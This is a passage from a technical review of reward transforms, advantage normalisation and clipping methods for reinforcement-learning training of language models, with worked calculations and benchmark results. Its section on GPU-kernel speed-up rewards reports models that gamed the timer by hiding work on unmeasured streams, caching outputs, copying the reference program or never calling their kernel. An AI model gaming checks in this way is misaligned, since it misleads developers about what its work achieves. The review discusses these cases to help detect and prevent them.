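Clipping at one standard deviation worked well against a single outlier in the earlier calculation, but the policy collapsed here, probably because the limits move. As the policy learns to earn higher scores, the running mean rises and raises the upper limit, so clipping never stops the scores from rising. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues set fixed ceilings on the reward, and lower ceilings improved the win rate.

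The comparison partly confounds the shape of the reward with the strength of the KL penalty. The paper lists a KL coefficient of 0.005 for these runs. Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, it shrinks reward differences at least fourfold, which makes the same KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to them. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw reward lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, so some of PAR's advantage may come from a stronger effective penalty. The log-sigmoid reward could also have done better with a coefficient tuned for it.

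A longer run suggests that saturation also helps. Over a second pass through the data, win rates fell under min–max scaling but stayed high under PAR. The sigmoid's slope falls towards zero at high scores, while the slope of min–max scaling stays the same. A weak effective penalty does not obviously explain the decline, because min–max scaling has a smaller slope than the sigmoid's maximum whenever the running range exceeds four points.

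This trial is better evidence about ordinary over-optimisation than about heavy tails. The reward model's estimated probability of beating the reference matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score lead of about 1.4 points, and was unreliable above that. The policy trained on the raw reward could therefore start learning from misleading scores long before any of them were extreme.

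### Why the benefit is smaller under GRPO

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on PPO's value network. The network learns to predict returns by minimising squared error, so large rewards can make its training unstable and distort the advantages. The network's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. Their theorem adds little to this explanation because its bound is loose. It limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their discount factor γ of 0.999, while a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

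A second set of experiments compared PAR with the raw reward on four models and several algorithms, using a dataset of helpful dialogues and GPT-5-nano as judge. With PPO and the raw reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed. With PAR, Gemma2-9B trained stably, and Llama-3.1-8B kept a win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward.

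The differences were smaller with GRPO, which has no value network. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base ended at 84% with the raw reward and 81% with PAR, but with 256 test prompts that gap could easily be noise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, outperformed GRPO with PAR on Llama-3.1-8B, reaching about 74%.

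GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also explain the smaller effect. If the scores in a group are close together, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over their range, and the division cancels its slope. For example, four answers that score 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 points above the reference have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 with the raw reward, and −1.38, −0.40, +0.49 and +1.30 with the sigmoid. The sigmoid shrinks the differences between these rewards by a factor of more than 100, but GRPO's update hardly changes.

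In the earlier example with an extreme outlier, the sigmoid raises the gap between ordinary answers from 0.018 to 1.02 because it compresses the outlier before GRPO computes the standard deviation. Small benefits on ordinary reward models therefore don't rule out a large benefit when a group contains a reward of 100.

Most of the evaluation relies on language-model judges. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from one PAR run and got win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, compared with 68.5% from GPT-5-nano. This supports the judge's average on that run, but they did not check policies trained on the raw reward.

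### Too little variance also slows training

Bounding a reward can go too far. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of rewards across answers that the current policy is likely to write. If these answers all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

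(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times longer. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so larger batches cannot solve the problem it describes.

An experiment to test the theory trained Pythia-2.8B using a policy-gradient method that subtracted a leave-one-out baseline. A strong reward model served as the "true" reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of data, and a sixth was built by compressing the differences in the true reward while keeping the order of answers. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but with all rewards on a common overall scale, it had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five.

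The perfectly accurate reward with low variance raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. Six models are too few for precise correlations, and the specially built one strongly influences them. In longer runs, the less accurate rewards lost their advantage, and the true reward could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

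Both findings depend on where the transform is steep. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at the reference and 0.0066 five points away. If the policy's scores lie five points from the reference, small differences between them produce about 1,400 times less variance than they would at the reference, and Razin and colleagues' minimum time is about 11 times longer. Applying a sigmoid to uncentred scores risks this, because a reward model's zero is arbitrary.

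Trials of bounded rewards show the same problem. Fu and colleagues found that an uncentred sigmoid performed much worse than PAR, and that one reference answer per prompt was enough to centre the scores. They tried σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred score. Its slope at z = 0 is only about 0.0004, and the policy learned slowly at first and later exploited the reward model. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, a log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero performed worse than the raw reward, and centring the reward without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

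A useful transform therefore keeps differences among the answers the policy currently writes and flattens scores beyond the range where the reward model is reliable. High variance alone does not make a reward useful. The earlier scorer with a rare reward of 1,000 has very high variance, but most batches contain no information about that reward. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but its low accuracy prevented a comparable gain in true reward.

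Multiplying every reward by a constant does not fix low reward variance. Razin and colleagues point out that it magnifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal, and it did not change their results in preliminary experiments. GRPO cancels the constant, except for its effect on the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

### Tested limits and untested settings

Papers limit rewards more often than they test the limit with everything else unchanged. *LongR* (2026) includes such a test for reasoning over long documents. One of its rewards is a ratio that cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, because the denominator can be close to zero. Replacing all values below −1 with −1 raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LongBench v2 from 36.23% to 36.98%. The benchmark has about 500 questions, so the gain is about four more correct answers. The limit did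 no visible harm, but the result is weak evidence of a benefit.

Some papers give a reason for limiting the reward. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) multiplies rewards of −1 and 1 by an exploration factor and limits the result to between −3 and 3. The stated purpose is to keep the scale of the advantages stable. This is sensible, since one answer can then count for at most three times its original reward, but the 3 is a setting and not an experimental result.

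Limits can also apply to rewards for individual reasoning steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one method that caps each step's reward and another that bounds the change between neighbouring steps. Both aim to stop a policy from collecting reward by repeating itself or writing longer solutions. The danger here is that many ordinary rewards add up, which limiting each one does not necessarily prevent.

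*ThetaEvolve* (2025) trains a model while the model searches for solutions to open mathematical problems, where rewards can be too close together. On one problem, the scores lie between about 0.90 and 0.96. The method rescales such a range to run from 0 to 3 and applies an adjustable curve to favour scores near the best known value. GRPO's normalisation would cancel a linear rescaling, so only the curvature would change the relative advantages.

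### Speed-up rewards for GPU code

Training models to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs) is a practical case of a task reward with no fixed upper limit. The model receives a program and writes a kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU and should produce the same output faster. The natural reward is

S = (running time of the reference program) / (running time of the new kernel).

Real improvements can be very large. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its reinforcement-learning system made multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix 64 times faster by replacing a full matrix multiplication with one multiplication per entry. Across the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark, the final kernels had a median speed-up of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. The maximum alone accounts for 15% of the sum of the speed-ups. These figures describe the best kernels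 after training, so the rewards during training may have had a different distribution.

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up, clipped to between −0.5 and 4. A twofold speed-up earns 1, and a speed-up of sixteenfold or more earns 4. The stated aim is to prevent outliers from dominating. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses a bounded reward based on the squared logarithm, so that real speed-ups count but timing noise does not outweigh correctness. It also turns off reward normalisation to keep the variance from collapsing or exploding. Its analysis of reward settings found that the overall scale mattered less than a usable gradient when few kernels succeed, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory.

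Taking the logarithm of the reward also changes which behaviour training favours. Suppose one approach always doubles the speed, while another gives a twentyfold speed-up in 10% of attempts and no change otherwise. The second has the higher average speed-up, 2.9 against 2, but its average natural logarithm is only 0.30, against 0.69 for the first, so the transformed reward favours the reliable approach. That suits a developer who will use a single attempt, but one who can generate many kernels and keep the fastest would want the second approach.

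In *DRTriton*, Guo, Lin and Yang (2026) make the most direct comparison of speed-up rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate PyTorch programs into Triton, a language for GPU kernels. They tried the logarithm of the speed-up and powers of the speed-up as the speed reward, and report that the logarithm worked best.

Their algorithm gives each correct kernel for a prompt a weight proportional to e^(speed reward/λ), where λ is a constant. Suppose λ is 1 and four correct kernels have speed-ups of 1, 1.5, 2 and 20. If the reward is the raw speed-up, the fastest kernel gets more than 99.99% of the weight. If the reward is the logarithm of the speed-up, the weights are proportional to the speed-ups themselves, and the fastest gets 82%. The logarithm's advantage may depend partly on this exponential weighting, which GRPO does not use.

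Raw speed-ups are also an unreliable measure of code quality, according to *CUDA Agent* (2026), because some operations are much harder to accelerate than others. A 1.1-fold speed-up on a heavily optimised operation may be harder to achieve than a 5-fold speed-up on a wasteful one. The paper reports that its own reward schedule significantly outperformed the usual speed-up reward.

### When an extreme speed-up is a measurement fault

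CUDA-L1 also reports how many speed-ups were false. Its original timer measured only the GPU's main stream (queue of operations). The trained model learned to write kernels that moved work to additional streams, which the timer did not measure. In the initial experiments, 82 of the 250 generated implementations (about a third) exploited this fault, and the reported overall speed-up was 18-fold. Li and colleagues fixed the timer by making it wait for every stream to finish.

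They also made each measurement more robust. They ran every kernel repeatedly for 30 minutes on its own GPU, alternating with the reference program in random order. They then split these measurements into seven blocks and used the median of the block means as the reward. If a speed-up exceeded 3, or twice the previous maximum, they repeated the test on another GPU and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. These steps catch random timing errors, but they don't catch a kernel that hides work from the timer, because it would produce the same false speed-up on every GPU.

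To reduce the influence of any single high reward, Li and colleagues standardise the speed-ups and clip the result at −1.5 and 1.5. They justify the limit by noting that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already a significant improvement. But the limit is in standard deviations, so the speed-up it corresponds to depends on the mean and spread. It is 1.5 when the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, but 15 when they are 3 and 8. Their table of variants compares training stages and ways of choosing example programs, so it does not show how much the clipping contributes.

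This clip also stops working once about 31% of the kernels share a fault, so it can slow only the early spread of an exploit. If a fraction p of the kernels has the same inflated speed-up and the rest have speed-ups close to 1, the standardised reward of a faulty kernel is √((1 − p)/p). At p = 1% this is about 9.9, and the clip reduces it to 1.5. At p = 1/3 it is 1.41, so the clip leaves it unchanged.

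Other false speed-ups come from kernels that do less work than they should. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), which uses coding agents to search for fast kernels, describes code that stored its output after the first run and returned that copy on later runs. The code passed the correctness checks and appeared implausibly fast. In *Dr. Kernel* (2026), some models wrote a kernel but never called it, so the timing was misleading.

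Many faulty answers do not have extreme rewards. *Kevin* (2025) reports kernels that copied the reference program and so earned credit for a correct answer with a speed-up of 1. Others wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on the reference program when the kernel failed. The researchers searched the code for the relevant commands and gave such answers a reward of zero. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six kinds of false solution, including kernels that only copy their input and kernels whose output the program ignores. It uses static code analysis and a language-model judge to catch them. Neither a cap on large speed-ups nor an alarm on the highest reward would catch a copied program with a speed-up of 1.

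## Training comparisons: robust advantages and clipped gradients

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and limit its influence later, when the algorithm computes advantages, likelihood ratios or gradients. Most trials of these methods use ordinary rewards, often pass/fail ones, so they are better evidence of how the methods affect normal training than of how well the methods protect against an extreme reward.

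### MC-GRPO: a median in place of the mean

Kim designed MC-GRPO for training with very few answers per prompt, where a group's mean reward is noisy. For an even group size G, the method works as follows:

1. Sample G + 1 answers, so that the group has an odd number.
2. Find the median reward.
3. Subtract the median from each reward, and divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD) plus a small constant ε.
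4. Drop the median answer, whose advantage is zero, and update the policy on the other G.

Suppose G is 4 and the five rewards are 0, 0, 1.5, 2 and 2. The median is 1.5 and the MAD is 0.5, so the advantages are −3, −3, 0, +1 and +1.

Kim compared MC-GRPO with GRPO on five combinations of model and mathematics dataset. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and Math-500 contains 500 harder ones. The table shows GRPO's accuracy followed by MC-GRPO's, in percent.

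| Model and test | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6 → 77.9 | 77.3 → 79.7 | 79.0 → 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Math-500 | 65.0 → 68.6 | 67.8 → 70.2 | 70.0 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Math-500 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 82.8 | 80.2 → 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-500 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 74.4 → 76.6 | 75.8 → 77.0 |

The average gain is 3.5 points at G = 2, 2.4 at G = 4 and 0.9 at G = 8. With 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 1.9 points, and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs. No single gain is therefore conclusive, but all fifteen are positive. On two small competition sets not used in training, MC-GRPO solved two more problems than GRPO in each comparison.

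The extra answer could explain the gains by itself. With pass/fail rewards, three answers are 50% more likely than two to include both a success and a failure. Kim tested this with a version of GRPO that also sampled an extra answer, kept the mean, and dropped the answer with the smallest advantage. On Qwen3-1.7B at G = 2 it reached 79.7%, far below MC-GRPO's 83.5%. (One table lists that MC-GRPO run with one extra answer and another seems to list it with two, so the comparison may not be exact.)

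Kim attributes the improvement to fewer advantages with the wrong sign. To measure these errors, he took 128 answers to each of 250 prompts, drew small subsets, and checked how often an answer's advantage had a different sign in the subset than in the full set. This happened less often when advantages were computed with the median than with the mean. In a separate training run, randomly flipping 5% of the signs lowered accuracy by about 4 points. This probably overstates the harm from a noisy mean, because random flips also affect the largest advantages, while a noisy mean mostly flips the small advantages of answers close to the centre.

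The accuracy reward in these trials was at most 2, and one GSM8K test added a formatting reward of at most 1, so the results concern noise in small groups rather than heavy tails. In the earlier calculation, dividing by the MAD still gave a reward of 100 an advantage of 498. The test with the combined reward would be informative because its rewards are more finely graded, but the caption of its results table describes the numbers as placeholders.

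### What happens when most rewards tie

The MAD is zero whenever more than half the group has the same reward. The Math-500 accuracy reward is either 0 or 2, so one of the two values always has a majority in an odd-sized group. The MAD is therefore zero in every such group unless a second reward, such as one for formatting, breaks the ties. Majority answers then have an advantage of zero, and minority answers have an advantage of ±2/ε, which is ±20,000 if ε is 0.0001.

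If every group is like this, the huge factor does little harm to the direction of the update, because it is the same for all groups and AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, largely cancels a constant factor. But it makes the KL penalty negligible next to the reward. Only minority answers contribute to the policy gradient, so a group of nine with three correct answers provides three useful samples instead of eight.

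Leaving aside how the loss averages over tokens, a short calculation shows that learning from the minority still points the right way. For one prompt with pass/fail rewards, the expected first update is the true gradient multiplied by a constant and by

1 − P(exactly half of the other answers are correct).

At a success rate of 50%, this factor is 0.5 for three answers and 0.73 for nine. It approaches 1 for very easy and very hard prompts, so the median gives those prompts somewhat more weight.

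Mixing tied and untied groups in a batch is more dangerous. GSM8K answers could earn partial credit, so some groups had a nonzero MAD. In the five-answer example above, the largest advantage was 3 in absolute value. A group with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 has an advantage of 20,000 at the same ε, and would dominate any batch that contained both groups. A small divisor alone can thus produce extreme advantages even when rewards are bounded. Putting a floor on the divisor, or not dividing, would prevent this. Kim's median version of Dr. GRPO does not divide, and it also improved most at small group sizes, which suggests that centring on the median is useful without dividing by the MAD.

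### RoVR-GSPO: limiting rewards and likelihood ratios separately

Li and colleagues used the outlier limits they derived for GRPO to design RoVR-GSPO. It builds on group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a method related to GRPO that gives each answer a single likelihood ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. RoVR-GSPO changes both the advantages and these ratios.

The algorithm first finds a robust centre for the group's rewards. It divides them into blocks and finds the centre of each block by minimising a loss that is quadratic for small distances and nearly linear for large ones. It then takes the median of the block centres and applies a correction based on quantiles, which recovers much of the precision that a median loses on ordinary data. In the limit of many large blocks with clean data, the correction lowers the variance due to aggregating blocks from 1.57 to about 1.07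 times that of a plain average.

Next, the algorithm passes each reward's distance u from the centre through the function

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ in absolute value. Only then does it divide by the root-mean-square of the transformed distances. This order avoids the dilemma of the common divisor described earlier.

In the earlier group of eight, seven rewards run from 0.1 to 0.7 and the eighth is 100. With one block and κ = 1, the centre is 0.55, and the advantages are +2.40 for the outlier, +0.35 for the 0.7 answer and −0.99 for the 0.1 answer. The gap between the last two is 1.34. The same method gives a gap of 2.61 when the eighth reward is 0.8, while GRPO gives 0.018 when it is 100.

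Li and colleagues' test on saved rewards, described earlier, gives a similar figure. The table shows the results for the largest shift, which is 16 times the standard deviation of the whole dataset.

| Method | Growth of the divisor | Contrast kept among the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary normalisation | 27.4 times | 0.036 |
| Robust centre only | 28.2 times | 0.035 |
| Robust centre and bounded distances | 1.9 times | 0.52 |

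Nearly all the protection comes from bounding the distances. At a shift of four standard deviations, the full method kept 0.53 of the contrast, almost the same as at 16 standard deviations, because χ had already flattened.

Protection depends on how large κ is relative to the spread of rewards within a group. In these data the typical within-group standard deviation was 0.165, so κ = 1 lets an outlier count as about six standard deviations. If another reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, an outlier could still inflate the divisor about 25 times. If it were 5, the function would reduce most rewards to little more than their sign. A developer who changes the reward model therefore has to choose κ again.

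For the likelihood ratio, RoVR-GSPO replaces the average token log-ratio with a smooth version of the same robust centre. A geometric mean already reduces the effect of a single extreme token, but GSPO's clipping range in these runs is only 0.9997 to 1.0004. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a ratio of 10 raises the geometric mean from 1 to 1.0023, which is outside the range.

Li and colleagues tested both methods on 3,072 saved answers. When they added a large spike to one token's log-ratio, the answer's log-ratio shifted about 26% less with the robust version than with the average. When they disturbed a continuous stretch of 20% of the tokens, it shifted 87% less. But an upward disturbance of that length changed whether clipping applied in about 48% of answers with either method, because even with the robust version, the shift of 0.006 was about 15 times the distance from 1 to the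 upper clipping limit.

### Which tail mattered in training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with rewards from either an answer checker or the reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and ran each of the four combinations of model and reward source three times. RoVR-GSPO had a higher mean than GSPO on all five benchmarks in every combination. Its average gain with the checker was 2.1 points for Qwen and 1.3 for OLMo, and with the reward model it was 4.0 for Qwen and 2.0 for OLMo.

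They then tested the two parts separately on Qwen with the reward model. These are the gains over GSPO, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Reward part | Likelihood-ratio part | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Gaokao2023 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
| Minerva | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| AIME2025 | +3.3 | +5.6 | +6.7 |
| AMC23 | 0.0 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| Average | +1.0 | +2.2 | +4.0 |

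On these averages, stabilising the likelihood ratios helped about twice as much as stabilising the rewards, but the uncertainty is large. The standard error of the 1.0-point gain from stabilising the rewards is about 0.4 if the benchmarks vary independently between runs, and about 0.8 if they rise and fall together. The 1.2-point difference between the two gains has a similar standard error. Stabilising the rewards may therefore have had almost no effect, and the ranking could change with more runs. Of the 4.0-point combined gain, 2.8 points come from two small benchmarks, with about two more correct answers on AIME2025's 30 problems and about three more on AMC23's 40.

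RoVR-GSPO improved on GSPO even with the answer checker, whose rewards are bounded. This supports the view that extreme rewards were not the main problem. The larger gains with the reward model are consistent with some benefit from limiting its scores, but they don't establish that those scores were heavy-tailed.

Better results from the ratio part don't prove that the ratios have a heavy tail either. With such a narrow clipping range, combining token ratios differently changes which answers get clipped even in ordinary batches, which may change the effective step size. Logging the tails of the rewards and ratios during training, and tuning the clipping range separately for each method, would help separate these explanations.

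There is less evidence from other tasks. On summaries of government reports, RoVR-GSPO scored slightly higher than GSPO on all three measures of word overlap for both models, with one run each. On tool-call annotation, its best validation score was 2.01, compared with 1.92 for GSPO, but there were only 80 test prompts, and the logs covered only the first 100 of 500 planned steps. This paper and Kim's are both preprints, so independent replication matters more than their exact figures.

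### Capping the advantage

A simpler method is to limit each advantage to a fixed range. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a small model to draft text for a larger one. The reward is the number of consecutive draft tokens the larger model accepts, minus the number it accepted from an earlier version of the draft model. The algorithm normalises these rewards within a group and then clips the results to ±C. The reward is already bounded, because each draft contains at most seven tokens. The reported comparisons vary the training loss but not the clipping, so the effect of clipping is unknown.

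Capping advantages after normalisation does not restore the differences between ordinary answers that normalisation has shrunk. In the group with a reward of 100, a cap of 2 lowers the outlier's advantage from 2.65 to 2 but leaves the gap between the 0.1 and 0.7 answers at 0.018. Without division by the standard deviation, the cap's effect depends on whether the mean or the median is subtracted. Subtracting the mean gives the seven ordinary answers advantages between −12.75 and −12.15, and a cap of ±5 makes them all −5. If the median is subtracted instead, the same cap limits the outlier to +5 and keeps the full gap of 0.60. Subtracting the median and applying a fixed cap is thus a simple way to preserve differences between ordinary answers, provided that the cap suits the scale of the rewards.

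### Scaling by the group or by the batch

An algorithm can subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common techniques for training reasoning models, found a clear advantage for the batch version on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The paper attributes this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. A lower learning rate might have had a similar effect.

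Results from other trials differ on how much the choice matters. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared scaling by minibatch, scaling by group and no scaling, and found no significant difference in accuracy or answer length. This may be because pass/fail rewards limit how much the standard deviation can vary between groups. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that a group of up to 16 answers with both successes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of about two.

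The factor can be much larger with graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two groups with rewards 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.45, 0.5, 0.55. Group scaling gives both the same advantages, although the differences in the first group are ten times larger. In the paper's trial on open-ended tasks, removing this scaling led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. The improvement was in the training reward, so some of it could come from exploiting the scorer.

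A retrieval experiment shows that the choice of centre matters as well as the scale. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) compared group normalisation, batch normalisation and centring within each group. Centring within each group worked best, and batch normalisation barely improved the model. The paper's explanation is that normalising across the batch made query difficulty dominate the advantages. The version of batch normalisation in *Part I* avoids this by still centring on the group mean.

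*SeeUPO* (2026) argues for batch scaling on theoretical grounds. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number does not change which policy maximises that batch's objective, whereas group scaling changes the relative weight of prompts. This argument applies only within a single batch. If the divisor differs between batches, batches with extreme rewards get less weight over the whole run, which biases the average update.

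None of these trials added extreme rewards, which could reverse the recommendation. In the earlier batch of 64 groups of eight, the single reward of 100 raises the batch standard deviation from 0.23 to 4.1, which shrinks every ordinary advantage 18-fold. With batch scaling, the gradient keeps a normal length but the outlier's group dominates it, whereas group scaling confines the harm to one prompt. The better choice therefore depends on whether rare extreme rewards or many groups with trivial reward differences are the greater problem.

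### Clipping the gradient in smaller pieces

Clipping the whole batch gradient has the same weakness as batch scaling, because it shortens an update without changing its direction. Clipping the gradients of smaller parts of the batch before combining them limits how far one outlier can turn the update. The closest language-model trial is the GPT-2 pretraining experiment by Nobile and Grohs mentioned earlier, which used 64 mini-batches of eight sequences per update. At every learning rate they tried, clipping each mini-batch gradient gave better results than clipping once at the end.

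Practitioners usually advise against clipping each mini-batch gradient before adding them together, because the sum is meant to reproduce the gradient of one large batch and clipping the parts biases it. But the method adds almost no computation, since the program computes every mini-batch gradient anyway. Clipping per sequence takes more computation because it requires a separate gradient for each sequence.

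In reinforcement learning, clipping each mini-batch's gradient could help a lot when a batch contains an outlier. The earlier batch of 512 answers, one with a reward of 1,000, can be split into 64 mini-batches. If clipping gives all 64 gradients the same length and they point in unrelated directions, the outlier's mini-batch supplies 1.6% of the update's squared length, compared with more than 99.9% under a single clip at the end. The other seven answers in that mini-batch still lose their influence, and clipping reduces the weight of a correct extreme reward as much as that of a false one. The GPT-2 result shows only that the added bias need not harm ordinary training.

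Some methods shrink an update based on the cause of its instability rather than its length. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) divides the gradient by the size of a bias term caused by clipping the likelihood ratios. This shrinks updates from mini-batches dominated by answers to which the current policy and the sampling policy assign very different probabilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and GSPO became unstable and their KL divergence spiked, while GRPO with this rescaling stayed stable. These runs are further evidence that likelihood ratios can destabilise training without extreme rewards.

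### Clipping likelihood ratios

PPO's clip sets no limit when a token has a negative advantage and its likelihood ratio has risen. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) studies this case in GRPO and proposes a version, ABC-GRPO, that clips the ratio before multiplying it by the advantage. In trials on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, trained mainly on mathematics, this case accounted for about 47% of clipping events. Limiting the ratio in this case recovered about 72% of ABC-GRPO's gain in Pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers is correct.

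The extra clip in ABC-GRPO blocks some useful corrections. When a bad token has become more likely, the unclipped gradient pushes its probability back down, but ABC-GRPO removes that push once the ratio passes the limit. It also removes the push that would restore a good token whose probability has fallen too far. The paper therefore claims that the method is stable, but not that it is optimal.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, argue for abandoning the clip. Once a token passes PPO's limit its gradient disappears, so nothing pulls it back if other updates carry it further. Their method, CFPO, maximises

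ρA − (|A| / 2ε)(ρ − 1)².

This function peaks at ρ = 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and at ρ = 1 − ε when it is negative. Beyond the peak, the gradient reverses and moves the ratio back toward the peak.

The comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with each batch reused up to 16 times. When training started from base models, GRPO collapsed at 8 passes per batch for the two smaller models and at 16 for the largest. CFPO broke down only at 16 passes, and the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable throughout. The two methods had similar accuracy on MATH500. On GSM8K, the smallest and largest models did worse with CFPO than with GRPO, and more often left answers incomplete or wrote in the wrong language.

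A second comparison trained Llama3-8B with a reward model. The baseline, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers and uses PPO's clip.

| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Following exact instructions | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2 | 3.5 | 59.6 | 0.603 |
| RLOO with clipping | 7.3 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 0.531 |
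| CFPO | 11.3 | 17.1 | 55.6 | 0.577 |

Models trained with CFPO exploited answer length less and kept more of their earlier abilities. Smaller steps could explain much of this difference. At ρ = 1.1 and ε = 0.2, the CFPO penalty halves the gradient from a positive advantage, while PPO's clip leaves it unchanged. Çağatan and colleagues kept the default settings for both methods. A comparison at tuned learning rates, or at equal KL divergence from the starting model, would show whether the shape of the penalty itself matters.

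CFPO also does not limit the effect of an extreme advantage. On the first step after sampling, ρ is 1 and the gradient is the same as the unclipped policy gradient. On later steps, both terms grow in proportion to |A|. An extreme ratio can also produce a larger gradient than under PPO. For a negative advantage and a ratio of 3, the weight on the score function is −3|A| under PPO and −33|A| under CFPO. The strong pull toward 1 normally stops ratios from growing that far, but a sudden mismatch between sampling and training software could still produce such a ratio.

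### The random-reward test

If rewards are random and unrelated to the answers, all policies are equally good and the true policy gradient is zero, so a method that follows it should leave performance unchanged on average. Earlier work had found that GRPO with random rewards could improve some Qwen models at mathematics. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues then used random rewards to test training algorithms.

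Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. Performance stayed flat under plain RLOO, without clipping, and under REBEL, which fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one random seed and fell under another. They conclude that heuristics such as clipping and normalisation stop PPO and GRPO from following the true gradient.

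Opposite changes under different seeds are ambiguous evidence for that conclusion, because a systematic bias would tend to push the policy in one direction, while accumulated noise can push it in either, even when the average gradient is zero. A second experiment gives clearer evidence. When the policy chose between two options with equal expected reward, GRPO drifted towards the option that the starting policy preferred, and the plain policy gradient did not.

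The test is good at finding bias from clipped likelihood ratios, but it can miss bias from robust treatment of rewards. When rewards are unrelated to answers, any advantage computed from them is too, so the expected update on the first step is the average advantage times the average score function. The average score function is zero, which makes the expected update zero, so even a method that discards every correct extreme reward would pass.

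Averaging the loss over each answer's tokens creates an exception for MC-GRPO. The score function is then divided by the answer's length, and its average becomes the gradient of E[1/length], which is generally not zero. This term cancels with mean-centred advantages because they sum to zero within a group, but median-centred advantages need not. If the reward is randomly set to 2 in 20% of cases and 0 otherwise, the median is usually 0 and the nonzero advantages are mostly positive, so the expected update favours shorter answers. If the reward is 2 in 80% of cases, the update favours longer answers. Running MC-GRPO on random rewards while logging answer length would show whether this effect is large enough to matter.

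### Where each method acts

| Method | Where it acts | What it bounds | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-GRPO | Centre and scale of a group's rewards | An outlier's pull on the centre, but not its own advantage | Changes the weight of prompts, very strongly when most rewards tie |
| RoVR-GSPO, reward part | Distances from a robust centre | Each distance, and so each advantage | Shrinks correct extreme rewards |
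| RoVR-GSPO, ratio part | Likelihood ratio of an answer | The influence of a few unusual tokens | Replaces GSPO's ratio with an approximation |
| Fixed cap | Advantages | The size of each advantage | Shrinks correct extreme rewards |
| Group scaling | Advantages within a group | Each advantage, at √(G − 1) | Gives trivial differences as much weight as large ones |
| Batch scaling | All advantages in a batch | Their overall size, but not one answer's share | Gives batches with outliers less weight |
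| Clipping the batch gradient | Combined gradient | Length of the update, but not its direction | Shrinks batches with correct extreme rewards |
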